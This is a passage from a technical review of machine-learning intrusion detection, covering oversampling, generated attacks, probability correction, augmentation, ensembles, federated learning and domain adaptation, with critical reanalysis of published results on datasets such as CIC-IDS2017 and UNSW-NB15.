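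Results on intrusion data are similar. *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD* (2026) added SMOTE to a network that already used focal loss. Focal loss multiplies each record's loss by (1 − *q*)^γ, where *q* is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so records the model already classifies correctly with high confidence count for very little. With γ at 1.5, a record with *q* = 0.99 keeps a thousandth of its loss. For attacks that gain access to a machine from outside, SMOTE raised recall from 80% to 95% but cut precision from 89% to 69%. For the rarest class, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights, F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.39. Four variants of SMOTE also lowered F1 on both classes. Focal loss had already made the rare classes count for more in training, so these results are evidence against combining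 SMOTE with focal loss, not against using SMOTE alone.

*Improving IoT Intrusion Detection Through SMOTE-Based Oversampling and Extended Multi-Model Evaluation* (2026) tested SMOTE on nine datasets of power measurements from connected devices. F1 rose by 0.26 percentage points on the most imbalanced dataset, which had 8,804 majority-class records for every minority-class record, and fell by 0.28 points on a mildly imbalanced one.

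### Correcting the probabilities

A classifier trained on balanced data learns that half of all records are attacks, so its probabilities are far too high for a real network. In Intharah and colleagues' comparison, SMOTE worsened the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, in 470 of the 636 cases. Bayes' rule gives a correction. If *q* is the model's probability, *a* the attack share in training after any resampling, and *b* the attack share on the target,

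corrected probability = *q*(*b*/*a*) / [*q*(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)]

The class weights above make both classes count equally, so *a* is 0.5. The table applies the formula to a model trained with these weights.

| Model's probability | Target share 1% | Target share 0.1% | Target share 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
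| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A flow that the model scores at 0.99 has an even chance of being an attack if attacks are 1% of the target's traffic, but is almost certainly harmless if they are 0.01%. Few organisations know this share precisely, so it makes sense to calculate this probability for a range of shares.

The correction leaves the ranking of records unchanged, so it cannot improve AUROC. It assumes that the model's probabilities were right for its training data. It also assumes that attack records and normal records each look the same on both systems, and that only their proportions differ. This second assumption usually fails on another network, so even the corrected probabilities are approximate. SMOTE adds another error because its synthetic attacks are distributed differently from real ones. Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration could not always repair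 the damage from resampling.

### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling has to come after the data split and use only the training records. If a researcher makes 100 copies of each of the 21 SQL injection flows and then sends 30% of all records to the test set, almost every SQL injection flow in the test set will have an identical copy in training. SMOTE can cause a less obvious leak by placing a training record on the line between a training flow and a test flow, so that the model learns from a partial copy of the test flow. If SMOTE runs before whole campaigns go into the test set, it can interpolate between a held-out campaign and the others, which defeats the purpose of holding that campaign out.

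Researchers often make the mistake of resampling before they split the data into training and test sets. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of SMOTE in full, from medicine, finance, security and other fields, and found this mistake in 46 of them. Adjusted for the number of papers in each period, the estimated share is 37% (95% interval 26% to 48%). All eight studies they found that measured the effect reported inflated scores.

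Copied records can also be added to the test set deliberately. *From Detection to Response* reports UNSW-NB15 results on a "balanced" test set containing 38,115 DoS flows. By Campos's count, the whole dataset has only 16,353, so the test set must include repeated or synthetic flows. If the copying came before the split, some of these flows also have copies in the training data.

### Generating attacks with neural networks

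A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other, one to generate records and the other to tell them from real ones. Unlike SMOTE, a GAN can generate records that don't lie on a straight line between two existing ones, but it still learns what attacks look like from the same few examples.

*Anomaly Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks in Host-Based Intrusion Detection* (Salem, Taheri and Yuan, 2018) was an early use of generated attacks to balance system-call data. Salem and colleagues discarded ADFA-LD traces longer than 1,024 entries and turned each remaining trace into a 32 × 32 image, with one pixel per entry. They then trained a Cycle-GAN, which converts images of one kind into another, to turn normal traces into attack traces. Adding 3,552 generated attacks balanced the training data for a small neural network, which they tested on 446 normal traces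 and 82 attack traces.

| Training data | Attacks caught | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 14 | 31 | 17.1% | 7.0% | 0.551 |
| Balanced with SMOTE | 67 | 196 | 81.7% | 43.9% | 0.689 |
| Balanced with Cycle-GAN | 66 | 169 | 80.5% | 37.9% | 0.713 |

The detector caught nearly five times as many attacks but also raised more than five times as many false alarms. The reported AUC does not show whether it got better at ranking traces. In all three rows, the AUC equals (1 + recall − false-positive rate)/2, the balanced accuracy at one threshold, so lowering the original network's threshold might have given a similar gain. The advantage over SMOTE is also uncertain, because Salem and colleagues saved the Cycle-GAN every 10,000 steps, reported the version with the best AUC, and describe no separate validation set. All the traces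 come from one machine, so the experiment does not test transfer to other machines.

More recent work uses harder tests. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026) left two attack types out of training on each of three datasets, then tested five detectors on them. Adding generated records raised AUROC on the unseen attacks and, in most cases, recall at a false-positive rate of 5%. This is evidence that generated records can help detect new attacks on a network the detector was trained on. But if one record in 10,000 were an attack, a false-positive rate of 5% would make at least 99.8% of alarms false, so few organisations could run a detector at that rate.

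*A transformer-BiGRU-based framework with data augmentation and confident learning* (2025) claims robustness in "cross-dataset applications", but the supporting test uses UNSW-NB15's own training and test sets, so it does not measure transfer to another dataset.

### Altering a feature that would change elsewhere

Deliberately changing a shortcut feature can remove the shortcut, whereas rebalancing cannot, because copied and interpolated attacks still carry it. In the two-feature example from the discussion of weight penalties, the shortcut *s* matched the label in 99% of source records and the behaviour *b* in 90%, and the model followed *s* under every penalty. If the developer replaces *s* with a random value in half of the training records, *s* matches the label in only 74.5% of records overall, and the fitted weights become 0.21 for *s* and 0.72 for *b*. The model then follows *b* and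 is right 90% of the time on both systems. Randomising *s* in just over 18% of records would be enough to make the model follow *b*.

The change lowers the score on the source dataset from 99% to 90%, so a developer who tested only on that dataset would think it was a mistake. The developer also has to know which feature to alter, because adding noise to timings doesn't stop a detector from relying on a shortcut in the port numbers.

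*Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (Yan, Lang and Li, 2026) reports a shortcut of this kind in the botnet traffic of CIC-IDS2017. Searching for packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes in a row finds 89% of the botnet flows, and 93% of the matches are correct, but one lost packet would break the pattern.

### A test on another network

Yan and colleagues designed an augmentation that imitates how networks change traffic. It works on the sequence of packet lengths in a flow, and on the gaps between packets if the detector uses them.

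1. Shift a fifth of the packets forward or backward by up to two places, as happens when packets arrive out of order.
2. Add noise to a fifth of the values, with a standard deviation 2% of that of the sequence.
3. Combine pairs of flows. If both have the same label, keep the slow trend of one and take the rapid variation from the other, within windows of ten packets. If the labels differ, average the two flows and their labels in the same random proportion. The averaging is an existing method called Mixup.

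Ten neural detectors were trained on one day of CIC-IDS2017 and tested on one day of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that contained web attacks. The recall figures and the false-positive rate for DF are calculated from the published scores, which imply a test set of 166 attack flows and about 13,000 normal ones.

| Detector | F1 without augmentation | F1 with augmentation | Recall with augmentation | False-positive rate with augmentation |
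|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D-CNN | 0.011 | 0.571 | 43% | 0.1% |
| MATEC | 0.340 | 0.520 | 43% | 0.3% |
| TMWF | 0 | 0.496 | 81% | 1.8% |
| SmartDetector | 0 | 0.426 | 43% | 0.8% |
| BAPM | 0.139 | 0.383 | 80% | 3.0% |
| Transformer | 0 | 0.380 | 43% | 1.1% |
| DF | 0 | 0.085 | 37% | 9.2% |
| LSTM, LUCID, Whisper | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |

Augmentation helped seven of the ten detectors, and five of those seven had caught at most one attack flow without it. This is much better evidence than a gain within one dataset, but the test attacks are less varied than their number suggests. Four detectors caught exactly 72 attack flows, DF caught 61, and BAPM caught 133, which is 72 plus 61. Most of the test attacks probably fall into two blocks of near-identical flows, so each detector's result would depend mainly on whether it recognised one block, both or neither.

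Imitating network changes seems to matter, at least for the 1D-CNN. Its F1 stayed near 0.01 with plain noise, masking, Mixup or simple frequency mixing, and was zero with shuffled segments of the sequence. It reached 0.513 with Rosetta, an earlier method that also imitates how networks rearrange packets. But on SmartDetector, plain noise reached an F1 of 0.535, better than Yan and colleagues' method. They tested the effect of removing each part of their method only on a different dataset of encrypted web-address lookups, where the test data came from different browsers, servers or attack tools than the training data. On that dataset, averaging flows with different labels contributed most, and the shifts and noise usually contributed less.

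The gains were smaller on real traffic. When training and test data were recorded at the same points on different days, the LSTM's F1 rose only from 0.750 to 0.762 on a private network, but that of another detector, Whisper, rose from 0.255 to 0.634. False-positive rates on the two real recordings were mostly between 5% and 25%, with or without augmentation. One of these recordings has unreliable labels.

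Augmentation can also reduce detection at the very low false-positive rates that matter when attacks are rare. In one of the tests on encrypted lookups, three of the four detectors that Yan and colleagues examined caught slightly fewer attacks with augmentation when the false-positive rate had to stay below about 0.1% to 0.5%.

### Varying normal activity and imitating another host

For an anomaly detector, which trains on normal records alone, rebalancing attacks has no effect. Its developer can instead add altered copies of normal activity, so that harmless differences between systems no longer look strange. The false alarms that Xiao and colleagues traced on a real machine, most of Nodlink's from changed file names, commands and addresses, suggest what to vary:

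- In paths and command lines, replace user names, version numbers and document names with others, using the same replacement throughout a trace or graph so that its structure survives.
- Replace the directories of one operating system with those of another, such as /usr/bin with /usr/local/bin.
- Delete event types that the target's logger does not record. A detector moving from Windows to Linux would train on some copies without registry events.
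- Stretch or compress the gaps between events to imitate a slower or busier machine.

These changes lack measured evidence on hosts. The cross-dataset test by Yan and colleagues used packet sequences, and the GAN experiment on system calls was limited to one machine. The argument for these changes is based on the causes of past false alarms.

Each change can also hide attacks. Giving programs random new names teaches the detector that unfamiliar names are normal, even though a plain list of known names and paths found 40 of the 49 attack processes on the Trace host of E3. It is safer to vary documents and user names and leave program names unchanged. Changing the timing of attack records can erase an attack such as Slowloris, which depends on long delays. If a developer deletes network events to match a logger that records less, a trace whose only sign of attack was a new connection will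 look normal but still be labeled as an attack.

A small experiment can test one change at a time by training the detector with and without the altered copies and setting both thresholds to give the same false-positive rate on the source. Both versions then run on a few normal days from another host and on an attack staged there. The change is useful if it lowers false alarms on those days and the detector still catches the attack. If false alarms and detection both fall, the change has only made the detector less sensitive.

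## Combining several detectors

A developer can train several models, called the members of an ensemble, and combine their outputs. Random forests and XGBoost, which appear in most of the tests above, are ensembles of decision trees. An ensemble usually does better than its members on the system that supplied the training data. On another system, the gain depends on whether the members still make different mistakes.

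### Ways to combine models

**Bagging** trains each detector on its own random sample of the training records, drawn with replacement, and averages the outputs. Each sample contains about 63% of the records. A random forest does this with trees, and usually limits each split to a random subset of the features so that the trees do not all rely on the same features.

**Boosting** trains the members one after another. AdaBoost gives more weight to records that earlier members got wrong, and XGBoost fits each new tree to the error that remains. Both correct only errors that occur on the source, so if a shortcut already separates the source's attacks from its normal activity, later members have few errors left to correct.

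**Voting** raises an alarm when at least *k* of *n* detectors do. The detectors can be different kinds of model, or copies of one model trained from different random seeds.

**Stacking** trains another model on the detectors' outputs. That model has to learn from predictions on records the detectors did not train on, or it will rely most on whichever detector memorised the most. For network flows, this means holding out whole campaigns. Even then, the model learns which detectors to rely on from source data, where a detector that uses a shortcut looks very reliable.

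A set of **specialised detectors** has one member for each type of attack. The system either lets any member raise the alarm or sends each record to the member that suits it best.

### Why the members' errors have to differ

Suppose five models each judge 70% of records correctly and make their errors independently. A majority vote is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

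10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

If all five make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time, like any one of them.

| Errors of the five models | Accuracy of each | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 84% |
| All wrong on the same 20% of records, independent on the rest | 70% | 79% |
| Identical | 70% | 70% |
| Independent | 40% | 32% |

The second row resembles a shortcut that makes every member wrong on the same fifth of the target's records. Adding members would not help much, because their vote cannot be more than 80% accurate. In the last row, voting lowers accuracy because the majority is usually wrong. Accuracy can fall that low on another network, as it did for the random forest that Hossain and colleagues trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT.

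Averaging scores has a similar limit. If each member's score has variance σ² and any two members' scores have correlation ρ, the average of *n* scores has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

When the correlation between members is ρ = 0.6, averaging even a hundred of them removes only about 40% of the variance. Averaging also does not remove an error that all the members share.

Detectors trained on the same dataset are likely to make the same errors. When an attack's flows are mostly copies of one another, like those of Slowhttptest in LycoS 2018, random samples of them give each detector almost the same examples. Sampling whole attack campaigns instead would probably make the detectors differ more. In tree-based detectors, choosing from a random subset of features at each split helps only a little if related features carry the same shortcut.

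Before building an ensemble, a developer can test the models on a second dataset to see whether they make the same errors. If two models are each wrong on 30% of the records, they would both be wrong on 9% of the records if their errors were independent, and on 30% if their errors were identical.

### Forests and boosted trees on another network

Cantone and colleagues provide a direct comparison between a single tree and an ensemble of trees. Their forests had 10 or 50 trees.

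| Source → target | MCC, one tree | MCC, forest | AUROC, one tree | AUROC, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.308 | 0.260 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → CIC-IDS2017 | 0.355 | 0.444 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| LycoS 2017 → LycoS 2018 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| LycoS 2018 → LycoS 2017 | 0.012 | 0.383 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The forest had a higher MCC than the single tree in three of the four transfers, by 0.37, 0.09 and less than 0.01. In the fourth, its MCC was 0.05 lower. The largest gain came where the single tree was no better than chance, and a simple linear model beat both there. Within each dataset, the tree's and forest's MCCs differed by at most 0.0012, so those scores did not indicate which would transfer better.

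The forest's advantage in AUROC is more consistent, at 0.08 to 0.27. A deep tree gives most records a score near 0 or 1, so it ranks them only coarsely. Averaging many trees produces graded scores, which leave more room to adjust the threshold on the target. XGBoost also beat the single tree in all four transfers, by 0.02 to 0.39 in MCC.

It is unclear whether bagging or boosting transfers better. XGBoost did slightly better than the forest on average in these tests, but worse in Campos's. When the detectors were trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, balanced accuracy was 0.79 for the forest, 0.65 for AdaBoost and 0.62 for XGBoost. In the other direction, the forest and AdaBoost both scored 0.66 and XGBoost scored 0.54. There, AdaBoost caught 63% of the attacks and the forest caught 40%, but AdaBoost also flagged about 32% of the normal flows, compared with 9% for the forest.

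### One detector for each attack

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Campos trained an XGBoost model to detect only distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which raised recall on DDoS flows from 0.2% to 68.4%, at 50.3% precision. A random forest specialised in infiltration, in which the attacker works from inside the network, raised recall on that class from 18.1% to 58.7%.

Part of the DDoS gain comes from how misses were counted. In the 0.2% figure, a DDoS flow counts as missed even if the model labelled it as another attack, which would still have raised an alarm. The specialised model also raised many false alarms. Its precision and the class sizes imply that it flagged about a quarter of the non-DDoS flows, some of which were other attacks. Campos had discarded most of the normal flows, and if they were all included, the same error rate would cut the precision to about 19%.

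Campos held out whole campaigns but stayed within one dataset, and tested each specialised model alone. It is still unknown whether combining the models' alarms would reduce false alarms. Each specialised model's alarms come with the name of an attack, so staff can lock accounts after password guessing or limit traffic during a flood.

The single-attack models that Cantone and colleagues moved between recordings suggest that specialised detectors also transfer for only some types of attack.

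### Borrowing attacks from other networks

An organisation may have plenty of normal traffic but few recorded attacks. For this case, *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022) proposes XeNIDS, a framework that trains one random forest per attack type on normal traffic from the organisation's own network and attacks from any available dataset. It first reduces all the datasets to 12 shared features, replacing addresses with "internal" or "external" and ports with broad categories.

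The researchers tested it on six datasets, using each in turn as the source of normal traffic. For UNSW-NB15, for example, they trained 9 detectors on its own attacks and 27 on attacks from three other datasets. Detectors trained on CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic, had an F1 of about 0.99 on that dataset's attacks. Their F1 fell by about 20% on botnets from other datasets and was only 0.38 on denial-of-service attacks. F1 returned to 0.99 after the researchers added detectors trained on attacks from other datasets. When they used only attacks from other datasets, some scores reached 0.999, which they considered suspiciously high.

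These scores come from a setup that could not be used in practice, because the researchers sent each attack to the detector that suited it. For attacks that no detector had trained on, they chose the best detector by trying them all on labelled samples. In real use, nobody knows in advance what kind of attack a flow belongs to, or whether it is an attack at all. Most of the published false-positive rates are below 0.001, but they do not measure how many alarms 36 detectors would raise together. The paper's formula also divides false alarms by the number of attack records instead of normal ones, which may be a misprint.

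Mixing networks also creates a shortcut. In the tests that used only borrowed attacks, every attack flow in the training and test data came from another network, and every normal flow came from the organisation's own. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly by recognising where a flow was recorded. The researchers give the example of a 100-megabyte file transfer that takes 8 seconds. Software that ends flows after 10 seconds records it as one 8-second flow, while software with a 1-second limit records eight 1-second flows.

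They looked for such effects in four detectors for Rbot, a botnet program, each trained with normal traffic from a different network. If the detectors had learned the botnet's behaviour, they should have relied on similar features. All four relied heavily on the total number of bytes but disagreed about most other features, so the researchers could not rule out that differences between recordings had influenced the results. They suggest checking this by running the real attack on the organisation's own network, but Rbot's control servers no longer work.

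They also warn about wrong labels and about poisoning, in which someone plants misleading records in a public dataset. In one experiment they cite, corrupting 5% of the data made the false-positive rate five times as high.

In the later paper *Cross-Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Guida compared neural detectors on three datasets and concluded that training on attacks recorded on the organisation's own network is crucial for a detector to keep its F1 when the network changes. The next section covers an alternative, training on both attacks and normal traffic from several networks.

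### A vote among copies of one detector

Copies of the same detector can raise very different numbers of alarms. Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of Velox on CADETS in E3, changing only the random seed of one preparation step. Four copies raised more than a thousand alarms each, while the other 36 averaged fewer than four. Voting looks promising here because it should remove alarms that only a few copies raise.

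Moon and colleagues tested this on FiveDirections and Trace, two E3 hosts kept out of their other comparisons. Before seeing any results, they set the number of copies to five and fixed the rule for choosing checkpoints and the number of votes needed for each detector. They recorded this plan in their own files, not in a public registry. To succeed, a vote had to raise precision, find at least as many campaigns as the average copy, and detect at least one attack.

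None of the four pairs Moon and colleagues tested, apparently two detectors on each host, met this standard. Three failed, and they do not count the fourth, which they call degenerate, as a success. When they varied the number of votes afterwards, they found isolated successes, but these pointed in opposite directions, and no single number of votes made the test succeed. They report the negative result and do not recommend voting.

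The test was small, and FiveDirections was a difficult host to test on. Every learned detector that Guerra and colleagues tried had failed on that host, and voting cannot find an attack that nearly all the detectors miss. The two hosts were new to the researchers, but each detector trained on normal activity from the host it monitored, so the experiment does not measure transfer.

Votes also raised many false alarms in other recordings. On CADETS in DARPA's next exercise, E5, a vote requiring four of ten copies of Velox raised 72 alarms in 1.67 days, of which three were correct. Those three covered both attack campaigns, but the published results do not include a single copy tested under the same rules, so the effect of the vote is unknown. On THEIA in E3, Moon and colleagues added harmless-looking events to the attacks, as an attacker might. With 5,000 extra events per campaign, the average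 number of false alarms from the four-of-ten vote rose from 36 to 3,447. All the copies processed the same extra events, so requiring several of them to agree gave little protection.

### Disagreement as a warning

If the detectors in an ensemble agree on the source system but often disagree on the target, the target may be unfamiliar to them. Measuring disagreement needs no labels, but there is little evidence in intrusion detection that it reveals an unfamiliar target. The closest test is a secondary one by Moon and colleagues, who used the false alarms that copies of a detector did not share to make predictions, presumably about where voting would help. Both of their positive predictions were wrong.

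Detectors can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In the earlier two-feature example, every copy of the model would rely on the shortcut, so the copies would agree on every record from the target but be right only half the time. A sharp rise in disagreement on the target's normal days is a reason to investigate, but low disagreement does not show that the detectors work.

### Costs

An ensemble of *n* separate models takes about *n* times as much computation to train and run as one model. With nested cross-validation, the 306 training runs in the earlier example would become 1,530 for five models. Forests are an exception in practice, because single trees train quickly and can train in parallel.

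The rule for raising an alarm matters more for the staff who respond to it. Suppose each of five detectors has 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and one record in 10,000 belongs to an attack.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone, or five with identical errors | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Any of five, independent errors | 99.8% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
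| Three of five, independent errors | 84% | 0.001% | 89% |
| All five, independent errors | 17% | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

Letting any one detector raise the alarm catches nearly every attack but produces nearly five times as many false alarms. This is the natural rule for specialised detectors, since each looks for something different. If 36 detectors, the number in the XeNIDS example, each had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their errors were independent, together they would flag 3.5% of normal records.

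The majority vote does well in the table only because the detectors' errors are independent. If one normal record in a thousand, such as one from an unusual software update, set off false alarms in all five detectors, the vote's precision would drop from 89% to about 8%. To measure how much voting helps, a tester can set thresholds that give the vote and a single detector the same false-positive rate on the source, then compare the two on the same normal days from the target.

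## Training on several systems and adapting to the new one

Regularisation, augmentation and most ensembles work with a single source recording. A developer can also add records from other source systems or from the target itself. Some methods for doing this need no target records, others need a few days of unlabelled ones, and the most demanding need target records that an analyst has labelled as attack or normal.

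### Merging recordings under common features

A detector can train on two recordings together only if each feature means the same thing in both. In *DI-NIDS*, Layeghy, Baktashmotlagh and Portmann (2022) count only six features shared by the original versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which have 42 and 75 features respectively. They instead used the University of Queensland's versions of the datasets, which share one flow format. Its fields follow NetFlow, which much network equipment already uses to report flows, so an organisation can often collect the same features on its own network.

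Merging datasets without resampling them can create a new shortcut. In the NetFlow versions, UNSW-NB15 has 2.39 million flows, of which 4% are attacks, and BoT-IoT has 37.8 million, of which 99.6% are attacks. A model could learn only to tell the two networks apart, flagging every BoT-IoT flow and no UNSW-NB15 flow, and it would be right on 99.4% of the merged data without having learned anything about attacks. Sampling so that every network has the same attack share removes this shortcut, because the network then carries no information about the label.

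Records from hosts need a shared list of events in place of call numbers and logger-specific names.

| Shared event | On Linux | On Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Start a program | *execve* | Process-start event |
| Open a file | *open*, *openat* | File-open event |
| Connect to an address | *connect* | Network-connection event |
| Change a registry key | None | Registry event |

Rows like the last one involve a tradeoff. Keeping registry events lets the model identify the operating system, but removing them loses some signs of attack on Windows. A shared list is also not enough by itself. Magic uses only general types such as "process" and "file", but it still failed in the Linux-to-Windows test by Xiao and colleagues.

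### Training together without sharing data

Organisations seldom want to hand over their traffic. Federated learning lets them train one model jointly while each keeps its own records. A server sends every participant a copy of the model, each participant trains its copy on its own data, and the server averages the returned weights:

*w* = Σ (*nₖ*/*n*) *wₖ*

Here *wₖ* are the weights from participant *k*, *nₖ* is its number of records and *n* is the total. The process repeats for several rounds.

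Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *A Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Scheme based on Federated Learning*, treated the NetFlow versions of UNSW-NB15 and BoT-IoT as two organisations. They removed addresses and ports and used equal numbers of attack and normal flows. The table gives the results for a small feed-forward network.

| Tested on | Trained on | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
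|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | BoT-IoT only | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.079 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Both, federated | 94.8% | 4.7% | 0.904 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Both, merged | 99.4% | 0.7% | 0.994 |
| BoT-IoT | UNSW-NB15 only | 91.7% | 19.3% | 0.869 |
| BoT-IoT | Both, federated | 94.2% | 5.7% | 0.930 |
| BoT-IoT | Both, merged | 94.0% | 6.3% | 0.938 |

The federated model scored 0.904 and the other model 0.079, but only the federated model had trained on labelled UNSW-NB15 flows, so the gain does not show that federated training improves transfer to an unseen network. Sarhan and colleagues do not report a model trained on each network's own data alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the second organisation's data helped. The federated model's false-positive rate would also be a problem in use, because more than half of its alarms would be false at the original attack share of UNSW-NB15.

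Popoola, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Deep Learning for Collaborative Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks*, include that missing comparison. They trained a detector on each of four NetFlow datasets, tested every detector on all four, and then trained federated models on all of them. Ordinary averaging worked badly. Fed+, which lets participants keep their own weights but penalises them for moving away from a common centre, worked better. The table gives F1 scores.

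| Tested on | Flagging everything | Network's own detector | Best detector from another network | Ordinary averaging | Fed+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TON_IoT | 0.856 | 0.949 | 0.859 | 0.761 | 0.987 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.050 | 0.841 | 0.103 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| BoT-IoT | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.527 | 0.843 | 1.000 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.225 | 0.939 | 0.378 | 0.430 | 0.980 |

With ordinary averaging, every network did worse than with its own detector. Fed+ beat the networks' own detectors by up to 0.09, so the participants gained something from one another. But an organisation that joins later has no weights of its own in Fed+ and could only take the common centre. The paper describes both individual weights and a single model sent to everyone, so it is unclear which produced these scores. If the individual weights did, the scores are little evidence of how well the centre would do.

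Cantone and colleagues make the general objection. Both studies tested the joint model only on networks that had supplied training data, as did *Generalizing intrusion detection for heterogeneous networks* (2022), which uses federated learning to train an anomaly detector on the same kind of data. Cantone and colleagues' summary of Popoola and colleagues' results mistakenly gives the TON_IoT detector's accuracies on the other three networks (0.79, 0.29 and 0.63) as F1 scores. The F1 scores are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.25.

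A leave-one-dataset-out version would be easy to run with the same data, by training on three of the networks and testing on the fourth. The sensible baseline is the best single-source detector, because merging helps only if the merged detector beats it. Removing identifying features before merging will probably not be enough. Hakim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bilal and others that excluded addresses and ports from three industrial datasets, and detectors trained on one of them still lost up to 30 points of macro-F1 on another.

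### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained model learns from a large, varied collection of unlabelled traffic or logs before anyone trains it to detect attacks. If the collection covers many networks, the model may represent activity in a way that carries over to new ones. So far there is little evidence of this in intrusion detection. The pretrained language model that Atif and Ali tested did worse than XGBoost on a second network.

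*NetVAD* (2026) freezes an existing pretrained traffic model and trains a small neural network to reconstruct the model's representations of normal flows. Flows that this network reconstructs poorly count as anomalies. The method needs no attack labels, and it drops network-specific identifiers, which detectors often use as a shortcut. However, its stated aim is to detect new attacks, and a detector that does this well on the network that supplied its normal traffic can still raise constant alarms on another.

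Chagna and Goldschmidt (2026) write in *Next-Generation Cyberattack Detection with Large Language Models* that nearly all published log models do well on one type of log or in one organisation but fail on new sources. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 19 million log events from eight simulated company networks, then used it to train a smaller model that judges a session in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. They chose not to score it on the standard benchmarks, so their results concern speed and cost more than how well the model works on new systems.

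One of their tests of older models also looks faulty. LogBERT, an anomaly detector for logs, caught none of 8,000 attack samples when the test set also included 2,000 normal samples, but caught 3,418 of 10,000 when the test set contained only attacks. They attribute LogBERT's failures to its threshold, but with a fixed threshold, removing normal samples should not change the fraction of attacks it catches.

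### Learning the target's normal activity

If unlabelled records from the target system are available, the simplest option is to train an anomaly detector on them from scratch. This avoids transfer, and on the Windows sandbox that Xiao and colleagues attacked, it worked much better on average than training on another Windows machine.

The training records may already contain an attacker's activity, as they did in one of the real cases Xiao and colleagues studied. An analyst can reduce this risk by first running existing rules over the training period and by looking closely at programs that appear on only one of many similar machines.

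Training a separate detector for each machine is also hard to scale. Xiao and colleagues collected data from services that cover about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux servers, and they consider one detector per machine to require too many resources. A compromise would be one detector for each group of similar machines, such as all the web servers built from one image. Whether this works depends on how alike the machines in a group are, which can be tested by measuring the false-positive rate on a few machines left out of training.

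### Aligning source and target

Domain adaptation uses the target's unlabelled records differently. It keeps the labelled attacks from the source and looks for a representation in which records from the two systems look alike, so that a boundary learned on one also applies to the other. The best-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), has three parts:

- The feature extractor, *F*, turns each record into a short list of numbers. In DI-NIDS it reduces 43 features to 10.
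- The label classifier, *C*, uses those numbers to decide whether a record is an attack.
- The domain classifier, *D*, uses the same numbers to guess which network the record came from.

Training solves

min over *F* and *C*, max over *D*, of  *L*_label − λ(*L*_source + *L*_target)

*L*_label is the average error of *C* on the source's labelled records. It leaves out the target, which has no labels. *L*_source and *L*_target are the average errors of *D* on records from each network. If *D* gives the correct network a probability *q*, its error on that record is −ln *q*, which is 0.69 when *D* is guessing (*q* = 0.5). Training adjusts *D* to reduce its errors, and adjusts *F* to increase them while keeping *L*_label small. λ sets how strongly training pushes *F* to confuse *D*. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training on the source.

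A small trick lets all three parts train at once. As *Securing Swarms* (2025), a study of anomaly detection for robots, explains it, a gradient reversal layer sits between *F* and *D*. It passes the numbers forward unchanged, but multiplies the correction that flows back from *D* by −λ. The update that would help *D* therefore pushes *F* the opposite way. (The formula printed in *DI-NIDS* minimises over *D* too, which would train it to guess badly, but the reversal layer described there gives the version above.)

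Layeghy and colleagues tested this on the NetFlow versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They compared a feed-forward network with a DANN built from similar parts. They also trained a one-class SVM on the original features and another on the features the DANN had learned. They call the combination of the DANN's features and the one-class SVM DI-NIDS.

| Detector | F1, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → UNSW-NB15 | F1, UNSW-NB15 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
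|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.031 | 0.308 |
| DANN | 0.173 | 0.619 |
| One-class SVM, original features | 0.862 | 0.157 |
| One-class SVM, DANN features (DI-NIDS) | 0.858 | 0.933 |

Alignment improved the classifier in both directions, although an F1 of 0.173 is still very poor. The DI-NIDS scores are far higher, but they may be F1 for the normal class rather than for attacks. Attacks are 4% of the flows in this version of UNSW-NB15 and 12% in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so a detector that never raises an alarm would have a normal-class F1 of 0.980 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.936 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. DI-NIDS scored 0.987 and 0.932 when trained and tested within each dataset.

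Common software for one-class SVMs labels normal records as the positive class, so the mix-up would be easy to make. If the scores are for attacks, the one-class SVM on the original features, which used no attack labels, beat a random forest trained with them by 0.06 in F1 within UNSW-NB15, at a false-positive rate of roughly 0.1%. That is hard to believe. Recall and the false-positive rate would show which class the scores are for, but the results include only F1.

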